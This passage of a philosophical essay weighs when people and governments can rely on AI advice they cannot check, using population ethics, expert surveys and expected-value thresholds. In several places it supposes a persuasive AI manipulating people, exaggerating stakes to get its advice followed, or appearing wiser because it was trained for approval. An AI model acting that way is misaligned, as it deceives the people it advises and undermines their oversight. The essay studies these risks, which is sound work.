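Dai has some evidence for this gap in understanding. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics. Solomonoff induction, a rule for ideal prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, does the same for science. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra binary digit. It then combines the programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. No computer could carry out the rule in full, and Dai admits that both formal accounts are far from perfect. But he says in the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson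 is correct* that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes turning to metaphilosophy after many years of work on probability and decision theory, and not making much progress by himself.

The two versions of the Williamson post take different sides. The earlier, shorter one called Dai a "metaphilosophical exceptionalist", someone who thinks philosophy is fundamentally unlike other inquiries, and sided with Williamson. Williamson classes philosophy as a science but, like mathematics, not a natural one. He accepts that it differs from the other sciences but thinks they differ from each other just as much. Theoretical physics, for instance, might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He thinks philosophy, like other sciences, advances through small contributions by thousands of people, so an AI that could do the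 work of scientists should be able to do the work of philosophers too. The longer version, written six months later, tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

Neither side has shown much about whether people could check the results. Scientists made enormous progress for centuries before anyone wrote down Solomonoff's rule, because bad methods tended to give answers that later failed. A disputed method does less harm when people can eventually see which method works. Statisticians have argued for a century about what a probability is, yet they design good drug trials. Williamson wants philosophers to do something similar. In *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), a talk about his advice to the profession, the logician Greg Restall credits him with recommending formal models that make a range of testable predictions. In ethics, though, philosophers would usually have to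 test those predictions against their intuitions about cases.

So disputes about method matter mainly where there are no outcomes to settle them, and they are hardly a separate reason for distrust. If Carl Shulman's proposal to score rules of reasoning on checkable questions worked, it would settle many of these disputes, but it would not make totalism any easier to test.

### Agreement among experts

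A patient who can't assess a surgeon's reasoning can ask whether other surgeons agree. This check is less helpful in philosophy, where experts agree less often. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers for the website PhilPapers. In ethics, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which makes duties and rights central, 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. On Newcomb's problem, 39% would take both boxes and 31% would take one. There was more agreement on other questions, with 59% thinking that free will is compatible with determinism and 80% thinking that the external world exists and that people can know about it.

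If only one of the three ethical theories is right, more than six in ten of these philosophers favour a wrong one. They presumably find the arguments for it convincing, despite years of training in finding flaws in arguments. This is direct evidence that experts often accept wrong answers in ethics, even when no superhuman AI is trying to persuade them.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers claimed that philosophers have not converged much on the truth about the big questions, at least compared with mathematicians and natural scientists. He observed that philosophers have plenty of arguments, but these rarely lead to agreement because someone who dislikes the conclusion can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much else. The usual result is a more sophisticated disagreement, in which both sides know exactly which premise they disagree about.

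Philosophers may disagree partly because questions stop counting as philosophy once people learn to answer them. Physics, psychology and much of linguistics began as philosophy and became separate fields once researchers had methods that worked. One commenter on the Williamson post defined philosophy as the pursuit of truth where all known methods fail. On that definition, the lack of agreement is almost inevitable, and it is little help in predicting which of today's questions will still be philosophical in fifty years.

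Philosophers agree about some things, especially which theories are wrong. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that they now know logical positivism is false, although a number of serious philosophers once believed it. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement has factual meaning only if experience could in principle confirm it or count against it. Experts in other fields also disagree. When Maximilian Schlosshauer and colleagues polled 33 participants at a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum physics, 42% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation and 18% the many-worlds interpretation. These interpretations mostly make the same predictions, so experiments have not settled which is right.

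That example suggests that disagreement is mostly a symptom of missing checks. Physicists agree about what their instruments will show and disagree about questions the instruments can't answer. Philosophers disagree more because more of their questions are of the second kind. Disagreement is still a useful symptom because surveys can measure it. Agreement is weaker evidence that answers can be checked, since nineteenth-century physicists agreed about the aether.

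### Answers that depend on people

One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubted that there is any right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. Dai replied that he had considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. If there is no right way, an AI could reason well by its own standards and still reach conclusions that people would never accept.

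Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, which is why he wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks of philosophy partly as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Suppose people with views about cruelty and medicine ask whether they may use pigs in experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend their views to pigs, but they might still care about extending them in their own way, even though they couldn't describe it well. An alien species would probably assess the safety of new technology much as humans do, because there are facts about which technologies are safe, but it might never reason about pigs as humans do. Carlsmith expects a capable enough AI to know how humans would reason about such things, and he worries more about getting it to reason that way itself.

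Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about truths of this kind, because people can verify what they would care about in other circumstances. A government could test an AI on this, at least roughly, by convening 200 panels of citizens, giving each a month to consider a moral question new to its members, and keeping all AI systems away from them. The AI would submit a sealed forecast of each panel's vote, and the government would score these forecasts like any others. The AI couldn't raise its score by persuading the panels, because they would never hear from it.

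A month of discussion falls far short of ideal reflection, so a good score would leave the government with a problem much like that of the forty-year treaty. It would know how the AI performed over a short period of reflection but would need to judge how it would perform over a much longer one. Panels might also reach different answers. Carlsmith grants that different people might endorse different ways of reflecting, and he compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do with the question of whom it should be aligned to.

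The government would also have to keep the AI away from the panels permanently, as another of Carlsmith's examples shows. He imagines an AI that sincerely wants to avoid manipulating people but isn't sure where manipulation begins. It could ask them, but it might foresee that their answer would depend on how it worded the question, so it would be choosing the answer when it chose the wording. A superhuman adviser that talks to people every day may be shaping the reflection they are supposed to use to judge it.

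The philosopher Stephen Stich questioned why anybody should want to reason the human way. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (1988), he wrote that many people care whether their thinking leads to truth, power over nature or happiness, but that only someone with "a deep and free-floating conservatism" would care whether it meets the standards built into their language. His argument is persuasive about physics, where an alien method that predicted better would soon win people over. It is less persuasive about pigs, because people can't see such a method succeed there unless they already agree on what success would be.

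Not all philosophical questions depend on human reflection. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Some questions outside philosophy do depend on something similar, such as when courts decide whether an old law on searches covers a mobile phone. If moral truth depends on what people would conclude after long reflection, that also tends to weaken the claim that ethics gets no feedback, because predictions of what people conclude after shorter reflection can be tested. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people would conclude, an AI has no special need to reason as humans do to get ethics right.

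### Taking moral answers on trust

Even if the government somehow learned that its AI was always right about ethics, it might still be wrong to take the AI's word, for a reason Alison Hills gives in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it in her own words or judge a slightly different case, such as wearing leather. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor doesn't know what those are.

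David Enoch (2014) replied in *A Defense of Moral Deference* that people who refuse to defer can put others at risk. Suppose someone tends to support wars at first and later decides they were unjustified, while a friend has usually judged correctly from the start. If the person insists on judging the next war alone and gets it wrong, other people will be harmed. It seems self-indulgent to accept that risk for the sake of one's own understanding.

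Enoch seems right about cases like the government's, where officials decide on behalf of people who may not exist for centuries. It matters more to those people that the policy is right than that an official understood it. Hills's point has more force when someone is deciding how to live. That person could still ask the AI to explain its answer, and might come to understand a great deal. But nobody can understand why eating meat is wrong if it isn't wrong, and being convinced by an explanation of a false moral theory would feel much the same as understanding a true one. So a person who wants understanding needs a way to check the answer as much as a person who only wants the answer.

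Enoch's example also depends on a kind of check. The person trusts the friend because of the friend's record, as assessed by the person's own later judgments about earlier wars. An AI could build up the same kind of record if people judged its moral advice years afterwards, provided the AI had not changed their minds in the meantime.

Hills's concern applies only to moral questions, so it gives people no reason to think for themselves about other philosophical questions, such as the nature of time. It does set ethics apart from chemistry, where people readily take a chemist's word that a substance is poisonous. But it would count against relying even on an AI that people knew to be perfectly accurate, so it isn't about whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can't explain why answers in philosophy should be harder to check.

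### Proofs and distant stars

Some philosophy is as easy to check as mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists, as one example of an intuitive claim, that for every property there is a set of the things that have it. In 1901, Bertrand Russell considered the property of not being a member of oneself. If there were a set of all the sets with that property, it would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. The intuitive claim is therefore false, and anyone who follows the argument can see this without trusting Russell.

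Population ethics has similar results. We can add a mixed world between the small and large worlds from the government's decision. In it, the ten billion people of the small world are slightly better off, and another 990 billion people have lives that are only just worth living.

| World | Who lives there | Score under totalism | Score with a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 billion at welfare 10 | 100 billion | 80 billion |
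| Mixed | 10 billion at 10.1 and 990 billion at 0.5 | 596 billion | −1,404 billion |
| Large | 1,000 billion at 1 | 1,000 billion | −1,000 billion |

The mixed world seems better than the small one, because everybody in the small world gains and the extra people have lives worth living. The large world seems better than the mixed one, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare and no inequality. So the large world is better than the small one, which many people find absurd. This is a version of a paradox from Derek Parfit. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd must reject one of the comparisons or deny that if one world is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. A totalist accepts the conclusion, and a critical-level theorist, as the last column shows, rejects the first comparison.

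An AI could produce thousands of results like this, some much less obvious, and people could check them in Lean, though they would have to read the definitions carefully, as with any formal theorem. They would learn which sets of beliefs are inconsistent, but they would still have to decide which belief to give up. Chalmers's point that premises are easy to reject applies to that decision.

Even logic has disputes of this sort when people ask which logic is correct. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed adjusting the rules of inference and the inferences people actually make until the two fit. Dicher (2020) warns that the tranquillity this brings is a "non-specific symptom", valuable only if the process behind it was good. So a logician can check whether a proof follows the rules far more easily than whether the rules are right.

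Well-tested physics gives people good reason to believe in stars beyond the edge of the observable universe, even though no one can check directly that they exist. Whether an answer that can't be tested directly deserves distrust depends on whether a theory that people have tested elsewhere extends to the question. No tested theory extends from observation to the value of an extra life.

That gap is the best reason to treat philosophy as special. It looks like a difference in kind, because people know how to check a forecast better, even if it takes decades, but nobody knows what would count as a test of totalism. It could still turn out to be a difference of degree if moral truth depends on human reflection, since people could then test an AI's predictions of what they would conclude after shorter reflection. The gap affects only some of philosophy, mainly questions about basic values and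 parts of metaphysics, though it also affects those questions when they come up in economics, law or medicine. The other differences are matters of degree or follow from this one, except for Hills's, which isn't about checking.

A narrow distrust drawn along these lines would cut across academic disciplines. Under it, the government could accept its AI's theorem about the three worlds, even though the theorem is philosophy, but could not rely on the AI's view of how a central bank should weigh savers against borrowers. The distrust would also have to cover the forty-year treaty and the assurance that nothing is wrong with the next model. People can test answers to related questions, but the tests they can run in time may still let most wrong answers through.

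## Deciding whether to accept the wider distrust

Distrust that covers the treaty, the safety report and the choice between moral theories is close to the wide distrust that the critic found absurd. Someone who accepts it can say that the argument does apply to unchecked AI advice in every field, and that people should distrust all such advice. Whether that is a good answer depends on what people would lose by distrusting the advice, and on whether they would do any better using their own judgment.

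### Using advice without believing it

People who accept the wider distrust can still ask AIs for advice. A pharmaceutical company can ask for a hundred drug targets and test the best of them, and a mathematician can ask for a proof and check it in Lean. Both treat the AI's answers as proposals and rely on the check. The wider distrust also doesn't require treating philosophy as a special case, and it is consistent with past failures in AI research, such as the convincing but false proofs that Feldman and Karbasi found.

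Proposals still take up people's time. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wants journals to reject AI-written papers partly for this reason. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes him as accepting that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But nobody can judge every argument on its merits, and he thinks a text is somewhat more likely to deserve attention if an expert chose its words. One commenter adds that people using AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. A philosopher who receives 1,000 AI-written essays and has time to study only 20 has to choose which ones to read, and letting an AI choose would mean relying on unchecked advice again.

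Distrust also changes how people read. Another commenter on Daily Nous gave Claude some half-written papers to continue and sometimes found its reasoning hard to follow. This reader had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense in the end, but lacked that confidence in Claude and felt there might be no point in struggling on. Giving up saves time when the passage is nonsense, but a distrustful reader will also give up on difficult arguments that are right, and these may well include a superhuman adviser's most valuable ones.

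### What people would give up

The losses are greatest where checks are slow and delay is very harmful. Suppose an epidemic kills 10,000 people a week, and an AI names an existing drug that it claims would halve the deaths. A trial takes twelve weeks. If the AI is right, waiting for the result leads to 60,000 avoidable deaths.

Doctors faced a similar choice in 2020. Many gave COVID-19 patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, because laboratory results made it look promising. Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that it didn't reduce deaths in hospital patients. The same trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did reduce deaths among patients who needed oxygen, although official guidance had advised against using steroids routinely. Plausible medical reasoning had been wrong about both drugs, and the trial corrected it in about three months. Some patients received dexamethasone during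 the trial, so checking a treatment and using it can overlap, which is much harder with a treaty.

Developers who accept wide distrust can't complete the plan to automate alignment research, because its last step is to trust a conclusion that a system is safe when AI systems largely produced that conclusion. They would have to wait for better checks, and their competitors might not wait. Wei Dai favours pausing AI development anyway, but a developer whose whole strategy depends on AI research would lose a great deal. Carlsmith proposes an order of work that would avoid some of these losses. AIs would first do the tasks that don't require their philosophical reasoning to match that of humans, then help people work out how to handle the tasks that do. He puts much of the work on safety cases in the first group and admits that this is controversial. Someone who accepts wide distrust would let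 AIs draft a safety case but would not rely on its conclusion.

Distrust of AI advice may do the least harm in philosophy. Carlsmith observes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. He thinks such a mistake threatens humanity's future only if it leads people permanently down the wrong path, and that they need to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole route. A government could leave population ethics unsettled for decades if it avoided decisions that permanently decided the question.

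He makes an exception for manipulation, which he thinks can't wait. An AI that lists ten proposals decides which to put first and how to describe each one, and it needs some idea of which ways of influencing people are acceptable. People who use it only for proposals therefore still rely on one of its philosophical judgments. They can reduce this reliance by requiring a fixed format or having a rival company's AI describe the same proposals. But nobody who uses a superhuman adviser can avoid its influence completely, so even wide distrust has to allow some unchecked reliance.

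### Whether AIs would be closer to the truth

Bentham's Bulldog objects to this caution, claiming that even if AIs don't find the right answers to important moral questions, they will probably come closer than humans do. If so, people who insist on their own judgment will usually do worse. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, once there is strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and open to changing their values.

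The case for putting AIs in charge is partly that developers can train them to be compassionate and honest, whereas no one guided human evolution toward those traits. AIs could also make decisions faster than any human institution. Nearly all human societies have practiced oppression, unnecessary war and torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. On this view, keeping humans in charge with AI advisers wouldn't be enough, because a human who could overrule a wiser AI would be like a beginner who could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

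We know that Magnus Carlsen is better at chess than a beginner because he wins. Suppose chess had no rule for deciding who won, and players could only argue afterwards about who had played better. A mediocre player might argue as brilliantly as Carlsen. We are in roughly this position when we assess the claim that AIs are better moral judges than humans.

On any single question, checking whether the AI or the officials are closer to the truth is as hard as checking the answer itself. If the AI recommends totalism, the officials favour a critical-level theory, and one of the two is true, people can tell who is right only by finding out which theory is true. They could compare the AI and the officials over many questions instead, but only if they knew the answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers on whether the AIs are better than the best humans, and letting AIs make lower-stakes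 decisions first, such as running a company. The survey would measure what impresses philosophers. The company's results would show a good deal about the AIs' competence and perhaps their honesty, but very little about their judgement on population ethics.

People can check some parts of the comparison. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence not to neglect scale like this, and researchers could easily test this. If it passed, they would know that it avoids one human mistake. But a consistent totalist and a consistent critical-level theorist would both pass. Bentham's Bulldog also grants that reflection may only make beliefs more coherent, so anyone with the wrong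 starting points would still be wrong.

The claim is therefore a reasonable guess about a well-trained AI. It is less reasonable about an AI trained to win approval, because the training that made its philosophy more convincing would also make it look wiser than humans, even if it wasn't.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans should make decisions in consultation with AIs for a while, and notes that teams of a human and a chess program once beat the best programs alone, but worries that people would ignore the advice they most needed. People are willing to correct the mistakes they least mind correcting, so an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously would probably have little effect. This is plausible, but persuasive errors can also be unwelcome, so a policy of following unwelcome advice would lead people to accept those errors too.

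It is also hard to say which arrangement is riskier in the very long run. Humans have kept harmful institutions for centuries, so Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human control that might later pass to AI is safer than AI control that might later return to humans. One proposal is a legal process for humans to take back control. The interview published by Forethought also considers whether people should instead bind themselves to the decision. This process would reduce the damage from a mistake only if a powerful AI respected it, and nobody could be sure it would until people tried to use it.

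### Whether human judgment passes the same test

A critic may say that the argument for distrust defeats itself, because if the officials can't rely on the AI's answer when nobody can check it, they can't rely on their own answer either. Matthew Braham, a commenter on Daily Nous, asks why human error should be preferable to an AI's accuracy. He had Claude mark one question on 49 ethics exam scripts, using model answers it took from his lectures, and concluded that it did better than he had. He had grown tired, missed things and been kinder to neat handwriting.

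Braham could reach this conclusion because his lectures gave him a standard for judging both markers. Nobody has a model answer for which theory of population ethics is true, so his experience doesn't show who would do better on that question. But his question is fair, and the best reply to the critic is to concede that the officials should also have much less confidence in their own view, since surveys show that experts in ethics are deeply divided.

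People still have reason to treat an AI's judgment differently from their own. They can choose not to defer to the AI, but they can't avoid using their own judgment, because deciding to defer is itself a judgment. This doesn't make their judgment accurate, but they need some reason to favour the AI's judgment before substituting it for their own.

The other reason is that human mistakes differ more. Suppose nine governments each have a 40% chance of getting a question wrong, independently. All nine will be wrong on about one question in 4,000. If they all follow one AI that is wrong 30% of the time, all nine will be wrong 30% of the time. Each government does better on average by following the AI, but the world loses nearly all its protection against everyone making the same mistake. Real governments share many prejudices, so the true difference is smaller. It would also shrink if they consulted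 AIs with different training.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

The argument for distrust is also philosophy. Premise 3 is a claim about what people ought to do, which no experiment could establish. So, the critic continues, anyone who accepts the argument should stop relying on it. Logical positivism has a similar problem, because its principle that factual statements must be testable by experience doesn't seem to be testable that way itself.

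This charge doesn't apply to much of the argument. Researchers can test premises 1 and 2, which are about what AIs and people can do. Part of premise 3 is arithmetic, since Bayes' theorem implies that passing a check doesn't change the odds that an answer is right if right and wrong answers pass equally often. The rest is the philosophical principle that people should rely on an answer only as far as the odds support it. Far fewer people dispute this principle than dispute totalism, and those who accept it didn't need a superhuman AI to persuade them.

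The critic also seems to treat refusing to rely on an answer as believing that it is false. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, a friend who refuses to bet on heads isn't claiming that it landed tails. Similarly, a government can decline to rely on its AI's argument for totalism without accepting a critical-level theory. Even if the critic is right that people should stop relying on the argument for distrust too, that would only remove an objection to the AI's answer. It wouldn't give them more evidence for the answer, because they still wouldn't know how often wrong essays are as convincing as the AI's.

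Some positivists, including Rudolf Carnap, came to treat their principle as a proposal about how to use language. People could similarly treat distrust as a policy and test how well it works. Researchers might have volunteers discuss 200 questions with a persuasive AI while the correct answers stay sealed. Half the volunteers would follow the AI whenever it convinced them, while the other half would change their minds only after an independent check.

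The result would depend on how often the AI was right. If it answered 90% of the questions correctly, the trusting volunteers would probably win easily, even though they couldn't tell its good arguments from its bad ones, but they would probably lose if it answered only 40% correctly. So a complete ban on unchecked advice can't always be the best policy. People who have good reason to think an adviser is usually right should sometimes act on an answer they can't check, and how sure they need to be depends on what they stand to lose.

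### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the advice is right, G what people gain by following it if it is right, and L what they lose by following it if it is wrong. They should measure both against what they would otherwise have done. Following the advice pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as:

p ÷ (1 − p) > L ÷ G

The left side is the odds that the advice is right. A 95.7% chance therefore justifies risking a loss of up to about 22 times the gain, and a 71% chance a loss of only about 2.5 times the gain.

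This fits a position that some philosophers already defend. Lange, in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, accepts that conversational AI can't meet the conditions for trust in therapy. But patients will treat what it tells them as reasons anyway, and Lange argues that they can rationally weigh those reasons in proportion to how reliable the AI has proved. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy gives AI systems genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on them.

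A stronger view, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) calls AI Preemptionism, holds that when an AI reliably tracks the truth, people should replace their own reasons with its verdict. This discards useful information even when the AI is reliable. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, an official is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The odds that the AI is right are 13.5 to 1 when they agree and 6 to 1 when they disagree. If acting on a wrong answer would do ten times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, the official should act on the AI's answer only when the odds exceed 10 to 1, which means only when they agree. An official who ignored their own opinion would put the odds at 9 to 1 every time and never act.

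A persuasive AI could exploit this rule by making the gain look large enough to justify acting on advice that is very unlikely to be right. If the gain is a million times the loss, a chance of about one in a million is enough. Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing over decisions partly because of gains this large. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, but warns against taking the number too literally. People should therefore estimate the stakes themselves before they read the AI's argument, and remember that a mistake affecting a quadrillion minds would also be enormous.

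### Applying the threshold

The table applies the rule to the four pieces of advice from the first section. All the inputs are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Decision | Chance the advice is right | Odds | Loss ÷ gain | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the drug target | 10% | 0.11 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Sell the drug after one successful trial | 80% | 4 | 10 | No |
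| Sell the drug after two successful trials | 99.3% | 144 | 10 | Yes |
| Sign the forty-year treaty | 60% | 1.5 | 5 | No |
| Sign a treaty to renegotiate every five years | 85% | 5.7 | 1 | Yes |
| Release the next model | 83% | 5 | 1,000 | No |
| Choose the larger population | 50% | 1 | 1.2 | No |

Testing the drug target might cost $20 million and bring benefits worth $2 billion if the target is right, so even a 10% chance of that justifies the test. But selling a useless drug would expose many patients to side effects and keep some of them from better treatment. If that harm is ten times as large as the benefit of a working drug, it takes two successful trials to justify selling the drug.

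Whether the governments should sign the forty-year treaty depends heavily on the alternative. If they could instead sign a treaty that they renegotiate every five years, they would lose a lot by committing to a bad treaty for forty years, here five times what they would gain from a good one. But if the only alternative was no treaty and probably a war, a bad treaty might be only slightly worse than nothing. If they would lose half as much from a bad treaty as they would gain from a good one, they would need only a 33% chance that the AI was right, so 60% would be enough. They should therefore sometimes sign a treaty that they can't check, because refusing is also risky.

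For the next model, the 83% comes from the ten favourable papers that rested on one shared assumption. If losing control of the model would be 1,000 times as bad as an early release would be good, the developer would need odds better than 1,000 to 1 to justify release, and 83% is only 5 to 1. A developer that mistook the papers for independent evidence would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 and conclude that release was narrowly justified.

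The same stakes can justify acting on a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose the current model reports that the next one is dangerous. Delay loses the developer 1 unit if the report is wrong and prevents a loss of 1,000 if it is right. Delay is therefore justified, at least while staff investigate, if the report has more than about a 0.1% chance of being right.

Such a demanding threshold might prevent the release of any very capable model, and delay also has risks. Suppose that if the developer waited, a careless rival would have a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe, and that an early release would prevent this. Releasing at a 17% risk would still be worse than waiting, but one more independent favourable paper would lower the risk to 9% and make releasing slightly better. A developer that wants to release should be suspicious of this reasoning, especially if its AI supplied the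 estimate of the rival's risk.

For population ethics, the odds of 1 assume that the government began undecided and learned nothing from the AI's essay. The larger world scores 900 billion more than the smaller one on totalism and 1,080 billion less on the critical-level theory. The loss divided by the gain is therefore 1.2 if the AI recommends totalism and 0.83 if it recommends the critical-level theory. Because the odds are below the first ratio and above the second, the government should choose the smaller world whichever theory the AI recommends.

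This calculation gives a unit of welfare equal importance on both theories, which is another philosophical assumption nobody knows how to test. If a unit mattered twice as much on totalism, the government should choose the larger world, again whatever the AI recommended. It might still prefer to start with the smaller one, because later generations could still add people, whereas adding them now could not be undone.

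The stakes here are also so evenly balanced that weak evidence could change the decision. If the AI were even 1.3 times as likely to recommend totalism when it is true as when it is false, its recommendation would raise the odds that totalism is true to 1.3, and the government should choose the larger world. Nobody knows whether the ratio is 1.3, exactly 1 or less than 1.
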